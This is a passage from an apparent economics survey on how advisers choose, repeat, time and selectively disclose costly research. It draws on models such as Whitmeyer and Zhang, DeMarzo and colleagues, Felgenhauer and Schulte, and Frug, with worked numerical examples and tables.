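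The adviser can also merge two findings that it plans to keep quiet about. This again lowers the cost of the research, and it doesn't change the principal's estimate after silence, because she does not see which test the adviser ran. That leaves at most one certified finding and one uncertified finding. Pei's proof for cheap talk uses the same kind of merger, but only for findings that the adviser would report with the same message, whereas here the adviser also merges findings that it could have proved separately.

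Whitmeyer and Zhang then let the cost of learning shrink towards zero. The outcome approaches the free-learning equilibrium that is Pareto-worst, meaning that neither side prefers it to any of the others. In the uniform example, this is the bottom row of the table. The adviser is indifferent between the three rows, so only the principal is worse off.

Even a small research cost can lead the adviser to choose the pass mark over an exact test. Suppose the cost is 0.01 times the variance of the estimates the research produces. Learning the exact state would then cost the adviser about 0.0008, while the pass mark costs 0.0004. The adviser saves 0.0004 by choosing the pass mark, but the principal's average loss is more than sixty times what it would be with an exact test.

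As in Pei's model, the adviser hides nothing from the principal. When it stays silent, it knows only that the state is below the line, whereas an adviser with free information might know that the state is exactly 0.03.

Raising the cost of research also moves the line. When the cost is 0.2 times the variance, the line falls to 0.125 and the principal's average loss rises to 0.056. As in Pei's example, an even split is the most expensive, so an adviser with a line below 0.5 saves money by moving it further down. When the cost is 0.4 times the variance, the line reaches zero. The owner then pays $4 million for a certificate that any firm could get, because the chief executive would treat its absence as terrible news.

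### Why certification can be too cheap

If the adviser already holds the evidence, the principal wants certification to be free, because an adviser that knows the exact state will then disclose all of it, by the unravelling argument. But Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if certification is free and learning is costly, the adviser learns nothing.

In equilibrium, the principal's estimates are right on average. An adviser that does research and certifies the result for free therefore gets 0.5 on average, minus the cost of the research. It could instead run an empty test, certify the empty result, and get 0.5 at no cost. This requires proof that it learned nothing, which the advisers in the last two sections could not give. But an adviser that needed a real result could do almost as well with a very easy test that cost very little, such as whether the state is above 0.01, which nearly every state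 would pass.

A certification fee gives the adviser a reason to learn, because an adviser who has learned can avoid buying a certificate that is not worth the fee. The table shows how the fee affects the principal in the uniform case.

| Certification cost | Line between silence and certification | Principal's average loss if learning is free and complete | Principal's average loss as the cost of learning approaches zero |
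|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0007 | 0.043 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

If learning is free and complete, every increase in the certificate fee hurts the principal. If learning is cheap but not free, she does best with a fee of 0.25, which puts the dividing line in the middle of the range, where a single yes-or-no answer is most useful to her. The adviser then spends 0.25 on a certificate half the time.

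She should also avoid observing which test the adviser chooses. If she could see the choice, the adviser would learn nothing, just as overt effort fell to zero in the last section. The adviser would then get 0.5 instead of 0.42. Whitmeyer and Zhang conclude that the principal never prefers overt to covert learning in their model, although both can leave her equally ignorant, as when certification is free.

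### Choosing among tests that can fail

DeMarzo and colleagues also let the adviser, here a seller, choose a test in secret, but their tests sometimes produce no result, and they first assume that testing is free. Their main finding, a "minimum principle", is that in equilibrium the seller takes the test for which buyers would pay the least after silence if they knew which test the seller had taken.

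A seller chooses the test that makes its silence look worst because it would gain by secretly switching to that test if buyers expected another. Consider two exact tests in the uniform case, one that works 75% of the time and one that works 96% of the time. In the earlier table, buyers' estimate after silence is 1/3 under the first test and 1/6 under the second. If buyers expect the first test, a seller that secretly takes the second will more often have good news to disclose, and will still get 1/3 when it stays silent. Its average price is about 0.547, compared with 0.5 if it takes the first, so the first test cannot be the equilibrium choice. Once buyers expect the second test, silence is worth only 1/6, and the seller's average price is back at 0.5.

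Sellers generally choose tests that are more reliable and less noisy, which is good for buyers. But the price after silence depends only on the results the seller hides, so the seller has no reason to prefer a test that gives more detail about the results it discloses. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that a pass/fail test, with the pass mark equal to the price after silence, does as well for the seller as the detailed test it is based on. With a 75% success rate, a test of whether the state is above 1/3 leads to the same estimate after silence as an exact test. By a new calculation, the buyer's average loss is 0.056 with the pass/fail test and 0.037 with the exact one.

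The seller is indifferent about this detail, as in Whitmeyer and Zhang's benchmark, where learning is free, so a small advantage determines which option the seller chooses. DeMarzo and colleagues expect simple certificates to dominate the market if they are cheaper to produce or more likely to yield a result.

They also find that these pass marks are too low. A seller whose firm only just passes gets the average price of all firms that pass, although the firm's value is much closer to the price after silence. Buyers' estimates would be more accurate if that firm failed. In the example, the best pass mark is about 0.58 instead of 0.33, and it would reduce the average loss from 0.056 to 0.045. If a regulator banned all pass marks below the best one, sellers would choose the best one. When testing is costly, a modest increase in the standard also helps by reducing the number of sellers who pay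 for tests.

### Advisers that want the detail

The adviser is indifferent about detail because both models assume that the adviser's payoff rises linearly with the principal's estimate. Many advisers are paid differently. A banker with a success fee, for example, cares only whether the estimate is high enough for the deal to go through.

*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) studies an adviser that wants a project approved. The principal approves it if her estimate of its value exceeds the value of her alternative, which only she knows. The distribution of the alternative's value has a single peak, so a rise in her estimate increases the chance of approval most when the estimate is near that peak.

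This makes the adviser care how detailed the test is. Below the peak, it gains more from a rise in the estimate than it loses from an equal fall, so it wants a test that separates mediocre projects from poor ones. In Shishkin's 2022 version of the paper, an entrepreneur wants investors to see such distinctions because even a moderately weak project has some chance of funding. Above the peak, the reverse is true, so the adviser prefers a test that doesn't separate good projects from excellent ones.

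Tests are free in Shishkin's model, but they produce evidence only with a fixed probability, which he calls reliability. When reliability is high, the adviser's test has three regions. It lumps together the worst states, which the adviser would hide anyway, reveals intermediate states exactly, and lumps together the best ones. When reliability is low, the middle region disappears and the adviser chooses a pass/fail test. Tests then often produce no evidence, so the principal does not judge silence harshly. This lets the adviser hide a wider range of states, until none is left that it would want to reveal exactly.

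Secrecy matters less here than in Whitmeyer and Zhang's model. At high reliability, the adviser chooses the same test whether or not the principal can see its choice. At low reliability, the adviser sets a higher pass mark when the choice is secret. As reliability improves within this low range, the principal becomes more suspicious of silence if the choice is secret, so the adviser lowers the pass mark to have something to show more often, whereas it raises the pass mark if she can see the choice. A buyer who hears that an industry's tests have become more reliable therefore needs to know whether sellers choose them in private before she decides what a pass is worth.

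A small cost of learning should do much less damage with an adviser like this. The detail about intermediate projects is worth something to the adviser, so it would still learn the detail if the cost were below that value. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model the detail is worth nothing to the adviser, so any cost is too much. Their result therefore applies most directly to sellers and others whose reward moves in step with the principal's estimate. DeMarzo and colleagues similarly find that curvature in the seller's payoff changes the pass mark, making it lower for a seller that dislikes risk and higher for one that can sell elsewhere at a fixed price.

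Free learning does not guarantee detailed learning either. In an example from Escudé, a project is good with probability 0.25. The adviser gets nothing if the principal's belief that the project is good stays below 0.4, a payoff of 1 if it reaches 0.4, and 3 if it reaches 0.8. The only available certificate proves that the chance that the project is good is at least 0.5. The adviser could learn the truth for free, but it chooses a test that, with equal probability, either rules the project out or raises the chance to 0.5. Its average payoff is 0.5. Aiming for 0.8 would not help, because the principal assumes the weakest finding the certificate allows.

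Escudé also shows that the certificates that lead the adviser to learn everything are those that recognise only conclusive proof that the state is good. In the same example, such a certificate would lead the adviser to find out for certain whether the project is good and to prove it in the quarter of cases where it is. The adviser's average payoff would be 0.75, so both sides would gain from the stricter certificate. Escudé proves that once an adviser can prove news good enough to raise its payoff, further certificates never leave it worse off, so keeping the weaker certificate available as well would not hurt the adviser here.

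### Why cheap effort could make silence so damning

In the last section, an adviser with a low enough cost of effort searched as hard as it could and disclosed everything, so the principal got complete information. She would have taken silence as the worst possible news. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, however, she gets no information when research is cheap and certification is free.

The two models differ in what the adviser pays for. In the last section, it paid only to make an exact test work more often, so it had to get the exact result to escape the principal's suspicion. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, the adviser pays for detail, so it learns no more than it needs. It can escape the same suspicion by learning only whether the result clears a pass mark.

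The model of DeMarzo and colleagues lies between these two once they add a cost of testing. Private costs differ across sellers, but each seller's cost is the same for every test. In one numerical example, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the average seller's cost is 0.2. About 47% of sellers take the test, and the price after silence is 0.44, not far below the 0.5 that buyers would pay without information. As the average cost approaches zero, nearly every seller takes a test. If the tests always produce a result, the price after silence falls to the lowest possible value.

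That doesn't determine what the disclosed results reveal. If every test has the same fee, a seller is equally well off taking an exact test or one that nearly everybody passes. The table compares the uniform case under each kind of cost, assuming tests can be made fully reliable.

| What the adviser pays for, as the cost approaches zero | Principal's estimate after silence | What disclosed evidence reveals | Principal's average loss |
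|---|---|---|---|
| A higher success rate for an exact test | 0 | The exact state | 0 |
| A flat fee for any test | Close to 0 | Anything from the exact state to almost nothing | 0 to 0.083 |
| Detail, with free certification | Close to 0 | Nothing | 0.083 |
| Detail, with a certification cost of 0.1 | 0.1 | That the state is above 0.2 | 0.043 |

Silence is bad news in every row, so the principal should treat it in much the same way in each. In the first three rows, the adviser almost never stays silent because the principal's suspicion forces it to produce some evidence. How weak that evidence can be depends on how research is priced.

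How an adviser pays for research is often easier to find out than how much it bought. An audit, for example, costs much the same whether the owner hopes for a precise figure or only a clean opinion, so the owner saves little by asking a coarser question. Consultants who charge by the hour are closer to Whitmeyer and Zhang's assumption, since each further question adds to the bill. When a chief executive receives a certificate from such a consultant that the firm is worth "at least $68 million", the owner may have stopped paying once it knew enough to avoid silence. The chief executive should not assume that the owner knows a higher figure or is hiding a disappointing one.

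## What is one good result worth if the number of tries is hidden?

A banker who dislikes one valuer's opinion can hire another, then show the chief executive only the opinion the banker prefers. That opinion is genuine, but its strength as evidence depends on how many valuers the banker hired to get it.

This example is a new calculation. A target firm is equally likely to be a good buy or a bad one. A valuer passes a good firm with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and valuers make mistakes independently of one another. If the banker hires one valuer and shows the result whatever it is, a pass raises the chief executive's belief that the firm is good from 0.5 to 0.82. If the banker hires ten and shows her one pass, her belief should rise only to 0.53, because nearly all good firms and 89% of bad ones get at least one pass from ten valuers. Repeated valuations would weaken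 the evidence less if the valuers tended to make the same mistakes, because a second opinion would then rarely differ from the first.

### The price of another try

The chief executive can't see how many valuers the banker hires, but she may know roughly what one costs and what the banker earns if she buys. Suppose the banker cares only about that fee and hires valuers one at a time. If a single pass is enough to make her buy, the banker pays for another valuation whenever the fee multiplied by the chance of a pass is more than the valuation costs.

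The firm passes the first valuation with probability 0.55. After one failure, the banker's belief that the firm is good drops to 0.11, and the firm passes the next valuation with probability 0.28. After two failures, that probability is 0.21. It never drops below 0.2, because even a bad firm passes that often.

| Price of a try, as a share of the fee | Most tries the banker will make | Belief after a pass | Belief if the banker has no pass |
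|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.55 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| 0.28 to 0.55 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 0.21 to 0.28 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.015 |
| Just below 0.21 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Below 0.2 | No limit | 0.5 | – |

If the price is below 0.2, the banker keeps hiring until it gets a pass, so the buyer learns nothing from a pass. If she buys only when her belief is at least 0.7, she would ignore a single pass whenever the price was below 0.21, and the banker would have no reason to hire anyone.

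The same valuation can therefore be worth less when a better-paid banker presents it. If a valuer charges $250,000 and the banker's fee is $1 million, the price is 0.25 of the fee and a pass implies a probability of 0.73. If the fee is $2 million, the price is 0.125 of the fee and a pass is uninformative. Disclosing success fees helps shareholders here, as long as the disclosure includes the amounts.

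At a price of 0.25, the principal can infer the banker's plan but not how many valuers it used. Out of 100 firms, 55 pass at the first try and 12.5 at the second. The banker puts the chance that the firm is good at 0.82 after a first-try pass and 0.36 after a second-try pass, but it shows her the same pass either way. Pei's full-communication result doesn't hold here because the banker can't buy a cheaper study that would have kept it from learning about the first failure.

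Hiding the valuations also makes her decisions worse at this price. If she could see every valuation, the banker would stop after one failure, and she would buy 45 good firms and 10 bad ones. With them hidden, she buys 49.5 good firms and 18 bad ones. The eight extra bad purchases outweigh the 4.5 extra good ones for a buyer who needs a belief of at least 0.7 that a firm is good.

### Asking for more than one pass

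*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) analyses the general case of this kind of adviser. The adviser wants approval whatever the truth, can run as many tests as it likes at a fixed cost each, and shows only the results it chooses. Each test is right with probability p in either state. The adviser stops after one failure if the cost per test exceeds 2p(1 − p), and never gives up if the cost is below 1 − p. If tests are right 90% of the time, these limits are 0.18 and 0.1.

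When tries are too cheap for one pass to be convincing, the principal can ask for more. Suppose a valuation costs 0.15 of the fee and the chief executive demands two passes. If the first valuer fails the firm, the banker gives up, because it would still need two passes for a firm that is probably bad. If the first valuer passes the firm, the banker keeps hiring until it has a second pass. So when the chief executive sees two passes, she can infer that the first valuer passed the firm, and her belief that the firm is good rises to 0.82, as it would after one honest test. The second pass adds no information, since a banker with one pass would always get another, but the cost of getting it deters a banker whose first valuation failed.

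The cheaper the tests, the more passes the principal has to require. At a price of 0.01 per test, the banker would keep testing through any run of failures to get fewer than 20 passes, so the principal would have to ask for at least 20. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that if tests are free, no number of passes is persuasive, even though the adviser could learn the truth almost for certain. With a positive price, persuasion can still be impossible if the tests are too inaccurate or the principal can't read enough results. For example, an editor with a page limit may be unable to trust a researcher who values publication very highly. Felgenhauer and Schulte note that appendices made up about 6% of the average *Econometrica* article in 1985 and 21% in 2009. This fits their prediction that editors need more robustness checks as computing gets cheaper, though appendices could have grown for many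 other reasons.

Several standards may be possible at the same price. In one example, tests are right seven times out of eight, and at a price of 0.25 the principal can require either one pass or two. Requiring two raises the chance that an approved project is good from 0.875 to about 0.97, and rejections remain equally reliable. The principal prefers two passes and the adviser prefers one.

An adviser that can design its own tests can also make itself believed by choosing a more informative one. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) find that the adviser runs one test whether testing is hidden or public. When testing is hidden, that test has to be informative enough for the principal to believe that the adviser would not try again after a failure. In this model, the principal therefore gets better information and is better off than when testing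 is public, although the adviser persuades her less often.

### An adviser that plans its research in advance

In *Disclosure of research results*, Henry (2009) also finds that secrecy can be useful. In the model, the adviser's preferred decision differs from the principal's by a fixed amount. The adviser decides in advance how much costly research to do, and can then report any part of the results.

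The principal can work out how many results such an adviser would have gathered. If she expects four and sees three, she assumes the worst about the fourth, so the adviser shows her everything. The adviser has to do more research than it would if she could watch, which leaves it strictly worse off. The extra research can benefit society, so a law forcing advisers to disclose all their results may reduce welfare. Henry also finds cases where the adviser does withhold evidence, which strengthen the argument for such a law.

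Felgenhauer and Schulte attribute the difference between their result and Henry's to when the adviser decides how many tests to run. If an adviser commits to four tests and shows three, it is obvious that one is missing. But if a banker decides after each valuation whether to pay for another, the chief executive has no fixed total to compare with the number she sees.

### An adviser that also wants to know

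So far, the banker has wanted the sale even if the firm was bad. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies an adviser that partly shares the principal's aims. A company would withdraw its drug if it were sure the drug was unsafe, but its safety standard is lower than the regulator's. Tests are free, and the company can keep running them until a deadline. They may reveal whether the drug is safe, and if they reveal nothing, that is weak evidence that it is unsafe.

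A version with one test and invented numbers shows how secrecy can help both sides. Of 100 drugs on sale, 80 are safe. The test proves that 64 of the safe drugs are safe and that 10 of the 20 unsafe drugs are unsafe. It is inconclusive for the other 26, of which 16 are safe. The regulator thinks that leaving an unsafe drug on sale is three times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, so she withdraws any drug that is less than 75% likely to be safe. She would leave an untested drug on sale but withdraw one with an inconclusive result.

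A lax company considers leaving an unsafe drug on sale only a quarter as bad as withdrawing a safe one, while a stricter company considers it one and a half times as bad. The table gives each side's loss as the equivalent number of safe drugs withdrawn.

| | Safe drugs withdrawn | Unsafe drugs left on sale | Regulator's loss | Lax company's loss | Stricter company's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
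| No test | 0 | 20 | 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Test that the regulator sees | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Hidden test, company reports only proof of danger | 0 | 10 | 30 | 2.5 | 15 |

If the regulator sees every test, the lax company doesn't run one, because after an inconclusive result it would lose a drug that it wants to keep. If testing is hidden, the company runs the test and reports the ten drugs that prove unsafe. The regulator can then infer from silence that a drug is 89% likely to be safe, and leave it on sale. Both sides do better than they would with no test.

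The stricter company would run the test even if the regulator could see it, so secrecy only raises her loss, from 16 to 30. Herresthal's general result has the same pattern. If the regulator starts out willing to keep the product on sale, hidden testing helps both sides when they disagree a lot about safety and hurts the regulator when they disagree a little. If the company cared only about keeping the product on sale, hiding the tests would make no difference.

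This comparison assumes the equilibrium that the company likes best. In another equilibrium, the regulator withdraws any drug the company is silent about, and the outcome is the same as when she sees the tests. Herresthal also finds that a regulator facing a lax company does best if she sees the results only some of the time. In the example, the lax company keeps testing as long as the regulator's chance of seeing the result is less than about 18%.

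### When the result is a number

A pass looks the same no matter how many failures came before it. If valuers report a figure rather than a pass or fail, picking the highest figure can make the report more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares one random reading of the state with the highest of several, when the principal knows how many readings the adviser could choose from.

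Suppose each valuation equals the firm's true worth plus an error with a standard deviation of $10 million. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of ten valuations is about $15.4 million too high on average. The chief executive can subtract that amount, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of only $5.9 million. The selected valuation is then a more accurate guide than a single honest one, because very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that the highest of ten falls within a fairly narrow range.

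Exponential errors have the opposite effect, because large overestimates are more common and the highest valuation is often one of them. The standard deviation rises from $10 million to $12.4 million. Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition that separates beneficial from harmful selection. They apply it to examinations such as the French *agrégation* for teachers, in which candidates draw two subjects and answer on the one they prefer.

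In another version of the model, the adviser chooses in secret how many readings to buy. The principal works out the number from the cost of a reading, as in the pass/fail example, and corrects for it, so part of the adviser's spending is wasted. But with normally distributed errors, cheap readings now help the principal, because as the cost falls, the adviser buys more and a single reported figure comes close to revealing the state. If the principal has to pay to read each result, she does better to accept one selected figure than to insist on any number of random ones.

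This depends on her estimating the number of readings correctly. If she thought the banker had hired one valuer when it had hired ten, she would take the $15.4 million at face value. Even the receivers in Farina and colleagues' experiments, who knew how many signals the sender could choose from, did not fully account for selection.

### Registering tests in advance

A principal could avoid estimating the number of tries by requiring the adviser to list each test in a public register before running it. If the register shows two valuations and the banker presents one pass, the chief executive can assume the other failed, which puts her belief at 0.36. At a price of 0.25, the banker would then stop after one failure, and a pass would again put her belief at 0.82.

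Registration can also discourage research. Herresthal's lax company stops testing if it has to register its tests and report the results. She cites a 2009 paper by Dahm, González and Porteiro, in which a compulsory register of trials and a voluntary database of results together make everything public. But companies then invest less in research than they would with the database alone.

An adviser that can no longer repeat a test may fake a result instead. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) gives an example of a researcher whose claim is true with probability 0.5 and whose tests are right 80% of the time. Publishing a true claim is worth 1 to the researcher, and publishing a false one is worth 0.7. A test costs 0.15 and faking a positive result costs 0.75. Without registration, the researcher tests up to four times before giving up. With registration,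 the researcher can test only once and fakes a positive result if that test fails.

Felgenhauer measures the quality of publication as the chance of publishing a true claim minus the chance of publishing a false one. In this example, registration lowers that quality from 0.204 to 0 because the researcher always publishes. If the researcher valued a false publication slightly less, at 0.68, they would honestly stop after one failure, and the quality would be 0.3. Registration therefore works better on researchers who care more about being right or who find it harder to fake results.

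Registration also doesn't stop an adviser from running further tests without registering them. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite a study of 4,209 US trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, which found that only 40.9% reported results within the one-year deadline. In their model, the adviser runs one public test and may then run more in private, showing only the results it likes. The principal doesn't know how many more tests the adviser can run.

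Whether the public test remains credible depends on what the adviser could gain from another test. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the principal chooses 0 if the chance of a good state is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 in between, and the adviser wants the highest number. If the public test leaves her belief at 3/4, she already chooses 3 and the adviser has nothing to gain from another test. If her belief is 1/2, the adviser could secretly run a conclusive test and show her the result only if the state is good, so she has reason to be suspicious if it shows her nothing more. Dai and colleagues prove that when the adviser's ideal public test leads to beliefs like 1/2, where another test could help it, and the principal is unsure enough about how many further tests it can run, the adviser does worse than if it could promise to stop.

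If the principal knew exactly how many further tests the adviser could run, the adviser could prove it was hiding no results by running that many meaningless tests and showing her every result.

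## What does the timing of a report reveal?

A chief executive who has to wait for the banker's advice can also learn from the length of the wait. The following example is a new calculation. The target firm is a good buy with probability 0.5. While the banker investigates a good firm, proof that it is good arrives at a constant rate of 1 a month, so the average wait is one month. A bad firm never yields proof. The banker discloses any proof at once, and after two months the chief executive has heard nothing.

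A good firm yields no proof in two months of work with probability e⁻², or 0.135. If she is sure that the banker worked throughout, the chance that the firm is good is 0.135/1.135, or 0.12. If she initially thought the banker was equally likely to work or be idle, she has to allow for both possibilities, as in the one-period example near the start, and the chance that the firm is good is 1.135/3.135, or 0.36. The chance that the banker worked is also 0.36.

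| Months of silence | Chance the firm is good, if the banker surely worked | Chance the firm is good, if the banker worked with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.33 |

If the banker is certain to be working, she can learn the answer from a long enough silence. If the banker may be idle, her belief levels off at one third, and she learns very little by waiting beyond the second month.

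The banker becomes less confident that the firm is good as it works without finding proof, so it may give up. Suppose it earns a fee only if it finds proof. It keeps working as long as the fee, multiplied by its belief that the firm is good, exceeds the cost of a month's work. If a month costs 12% of the fee, it stops after about two months, when its belief has fallen to 0.12. After that, the chief executive learns nothing more from silence, so her belief never falls below the monthly cost as a share of the fee. A long silence is therefore weaker evidence against the firm when research is expensive.

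These figures are for a case in which only good news can arrive. If proof that a firm is bad arrived at the same rate, two months of silence would leave the chance that the firm is good at 0.5, but the chance that the banker had worked would fall from 0.5 to 0.12.

### What a delay can prove

A report's date limits how much research the adviser can have done. A banker that gives its opinion after two days can't have finished a three-week study, but an opinion given after three weeks shows only that the banker had time for one. If a week of research costs $50,000 and a week of waiting is free, a banker that offers only its word can do nothing for three weeks and then give the same opinion as one that did the study. The delay shows effort only if waiting would have cost the banker as much as working, or if the findings were worth the extra cost to the banker.

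A principal who receives hard evidence may want to know when the adviser got it. A signed contract usually has a date, but an old photograph may not. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, Kolb and Zhou (2026) study how much a verifiable date matters when the state can change, as a firm's prospects do. The adviser gets one piece of evidence at a random time and wants the principal's belief to be as high as possible at every moment.

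If the evidence has a verifiable date, the adviser discloses good evidence at once, because waiting cannot make it look newer. It holds back bad evidence until it is too old to lower the principal's belief. Suppose good and bad spells each last a year on average, the adviser waits two years on average for its evidence, and the principal starts with a belief of 0.5. In a new calculation using the paper's formulas, the adviser discloses bad evidence about 14 months after getting it.

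If good evidence carries no date, the adviser may also withhold it and later present it as new. This is most tempting when the principal is already optimistic, because the adviser then loses little by staying silent. Suppose a good state turns permanently bad at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the adviser discounts the future at the same rate. In the equilibrium that Kolb and Zhou construct, the adviser discloses good evidence at once only if the principal's initial belief is at most 0.5. If her belief starts above 0.75, the adviser at first discloses nothing. Undated proof that arrives late may therefore come from a slow search or from an adviser that has had it for months.

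### Why bad news brings out more bad news

An adviser may also time its disclosure to follow public news. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, study a firm whose investors do not know whether or when it has learned something. In their model, bad market news can trigger an immediate announcement, while good market news slows announcements, so negative announcements cluster.

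A new calculation with the uniform state from earlier sections shows how this can happen. The adviser has exact evidence from the start with probability 0.75. It can disclose it before or after public news arrives, and it cares equally about the principal's estimate at both times. The probability of good news equals the state, so if the state is 0.7, the news is good 70% of the time.

Before the news, the principal's estimate after silence is 0.34, but the adviser discloses only findings above 0.39. An adviser with a finding of 0.36 could raise her estimate now by disclosing it, but prefers to wait because good news might raise her estimate further. If the news is bad, the estimate after silence drops to 0.21, and advisers with findings between 0.21 and 0.39, about a quarter of those still silent, disclose at once. If the news is good, the estimate after silence rises to 0.54, which is higher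 than any finding still hidden, so nobody discloses.

The pattern depends on the adviser having had a chance to disclose before the news. Without that chance, an adviser with evidence would disclose 62% of the time after bad news and 73% after good news. Acharya and colleagues also find that the clustering occurs only when firms can disclose before the outside information arrives.

In the example, a principal who sees a disclosure straight after bad news can infer that the adviser had been hiding the finding. In a model where evidence can arrive at any time, she could not be sure, because the adviser might have just found it.

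### Why investors may reward a late disclosure

In *Not Only What but Also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) find that investors should interpret a manager's later disclosures more favourably than earlier ones, even though a manager who discloses late may have been hiding something. In their model, a manager may learn two results over two periods, for example about revenues and costs. Investors see when the manager discloses a result but not when the manager learned it.

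The timing of a report matters because it affects what the principal can infer about the missing result. Suppose a manager discloses an excellent revenue figure and says nothing about costs. Given that figure, the cost result is equally likely to add nothing, $10 million or $80 million to the firm's value. In each period, the manager has a 50% chance of learning any result not yet known. These numbers are invented.

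Of 12 such managers, six learn the cost result in the first period, three in the second, and three never do. If the revenue figure came out in the first period, nine of the 12 say nothing about costs. Three of the nine don't know the cost result, which is worth $30 million on average. Another three know that it adds nothing, and the other three know that it adds $10 million. The average over the nine is $13.3 million, so a manager with the $10 million result does better to hide it.

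Now suppose the manager learned the revenue figure only in the second period and disclosed it then. Two of the three managers with the $10 million cost result would have known that result in the first period. They would have disclosed it on its own then, because investors had not yet seen the revenue figure and expected less from the firm. Since this manager said nothing about costs, investors can rule those two out. Their results were below the average, so excluding them raises it to $14.3 million, and the later disclosure brings a higher price.

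The working paper by Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012) proves that the final price is never lower when a result is disclosed later rather than earlier. The proof covers equilibria that treat the two results alike and in which a better disclosed result brings a higher price. When values and errors are normally distributed and the chance of learning a result is below 0.95, there is an equilibrium in which later disclosure brings a strictly higher final price for good enough results.

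The result requires that the manager might be hiding a second piece of evidence, and the firm in Acharya and colleagues' model has no second piece. It also assumes that good and bad results take equally long to arrive. If bad results tended to take longer, a late disclosure could be bad news about the firm. Some managers disclose early instead of waiting for the better price, because disclosing early raises the price in the first period. Those who care more about the short-term price, for example because their firm is about to issue shares, disclose early more often.

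### When the date carries the whole message

Timing can also make cheap talk more informative, even when the principal can't see the research and the adviser can't prove anything. Frug (2015), in *Strategic Gradual Learning and Information Transmission*, describes a patient who is equally likely to be healthy, mildly ill or severely ill, and whose ideal spending on treatment is 0, 1 or 2 respectively. The doctor agrees that a healthy patient should spend nothing, but wants an ill one to spend 1 more than her ideal. Each loses the square of the gap between their own ideal and what she spends.

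A doctor who already knew the patient's condition would exaggerate a mild illness, so the patient could learn only whether she was ill, and if she was, she would spend 1.5. But suppose the doctor starts out ignorant and has two free tests, one for each illness, each of which takes a day. The patient sees neither the tests nor their results. In one equilibrium, the patient then learns her exact condition.

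In this equilibrium, the patient believes a report of severe illness only if it comes at the end of the first day. The doctor has only one chance to get her to spend 2, so he tests for the severe illness first. If the test is positive, he says so at once. If it is negative, claiming a severe illness would give him an average loss of 2, because the patient might be healthy and spend heavily anyway. He reduces his loss to 0.5 by testing for the mild illness and reporting truthfully the next day.

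The doctor could instead test for the mild illness first, and call it severe if the test was positive. But the doctor would then discover a severe illness only on the second day, when the patient would no longer spend 2. The average loss from this plan is 1.33, compared with 0.67 from the honest plan. The honest plan's loss is also lower than the average loss of 0.83 for a doctor who knew everything from the start.

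When a report comes early, the patient can infer that the doctor had time for only one test and work out which test it was, so the doctor wouldn't need to name the illness. In Frug's general model, an adviser who wants higher decisions checks the states from the highest down and reports as soon as a test is positive, so the principal can identify the state from the date alone.

The assumption that tests are free ensures that the doctor uses the second day to run a test. An earlier draft, Frug (2013), *Strategic Learning And Information Transmission*, observes that replacing an idle period with a free, secret test can never hurt the adviser. If each test in the example cost the doctor 0.6, a doctor whose first test was negative would skip the second, wait until the next day and say "mild", and the patient couldn't tell this delay from one spent testing.

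The severe illness also has to be at least a third as likely as the mild one. Otherwise, the doctor would test for the mild illness first and exaggerate. If the doctor could run both tests on the first day, the patient would again face an adviser who knows everything while she is still willing to spend 2.

The gain from gradual learning can be large when there are more states. Frug (2014), a later draft, considers a healthy state and ten illnesses of increasing severity. The doctor again wants to spend 1 more than the patient does. A doctor who knew the illness from the start could reveal only whether it was number 1, between 2 and 4, or between 5 and 10. With one test a day, the patient can learn exactly which illness she has.

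The healthy state also matters because it gives the doctor a reason not to raise false alarms. Without it, a doctor who has ruled out all the serious illnesses has little to lose by exaggerating. The 2013 draft shows that the patient then can't tell illness 2 from illness 3, although she can still identify every other illness.

### Waiting for news that may be fake

*Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) studies a principal who waits for news from an adviser who may secretly be able to fake it. In one example, an investor waits for a startup to produce a working prototype. The startup doesn't know whether its product will succeed. It would abandon a product it knew would fail, but when neither side knows, it is more eager than the investor to go ahead.

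These invented numbers fit the paper's formulas. The product is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal probability. Abandoning it is worth 0.6 to the investor and 0.4 to the startup. Both discount the future at 10% a year. Genuine news settles whether the product works, and arrives at a rate of 1.5/(1 + t) after t years. The startup can fake good news with probability 10%.

If all news were genuine, the investor would wait four years and then abandon the product. A startup that can fake news would like to wait until just before then to fake success, since genuine news might arrive first and save it from a bad product. But the investor would disbelieve news that arrived at that point, so the startup would have to fake it a little earlier. Repeating this reasoning moves the faking earlier still, but not all the way to the start. In equilibrium, the startup fakes at a random time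 between 2.8 and 4 years, and the investor may give up at any time in the same period.

| When good news arrives | Chance that the product will succeed |
|---|---|
| Before 2.8 years | 1 |
| Just after 2.8 years | 0.75 |
| 3.5 years | 0.86 |
| 4 years | 1 |

Good news becomes less credible at 2.8 years. It then gradually becomes more credible again, because a startup that could fake good news would probably have done so already. If there is still no news after 3.5 years, the chance that the startup can fake it has fallen from 10% to 1.6%. The investor goes ahead whenever good news arrives, because the chance of success is then at least 75% and she needs only 60%.

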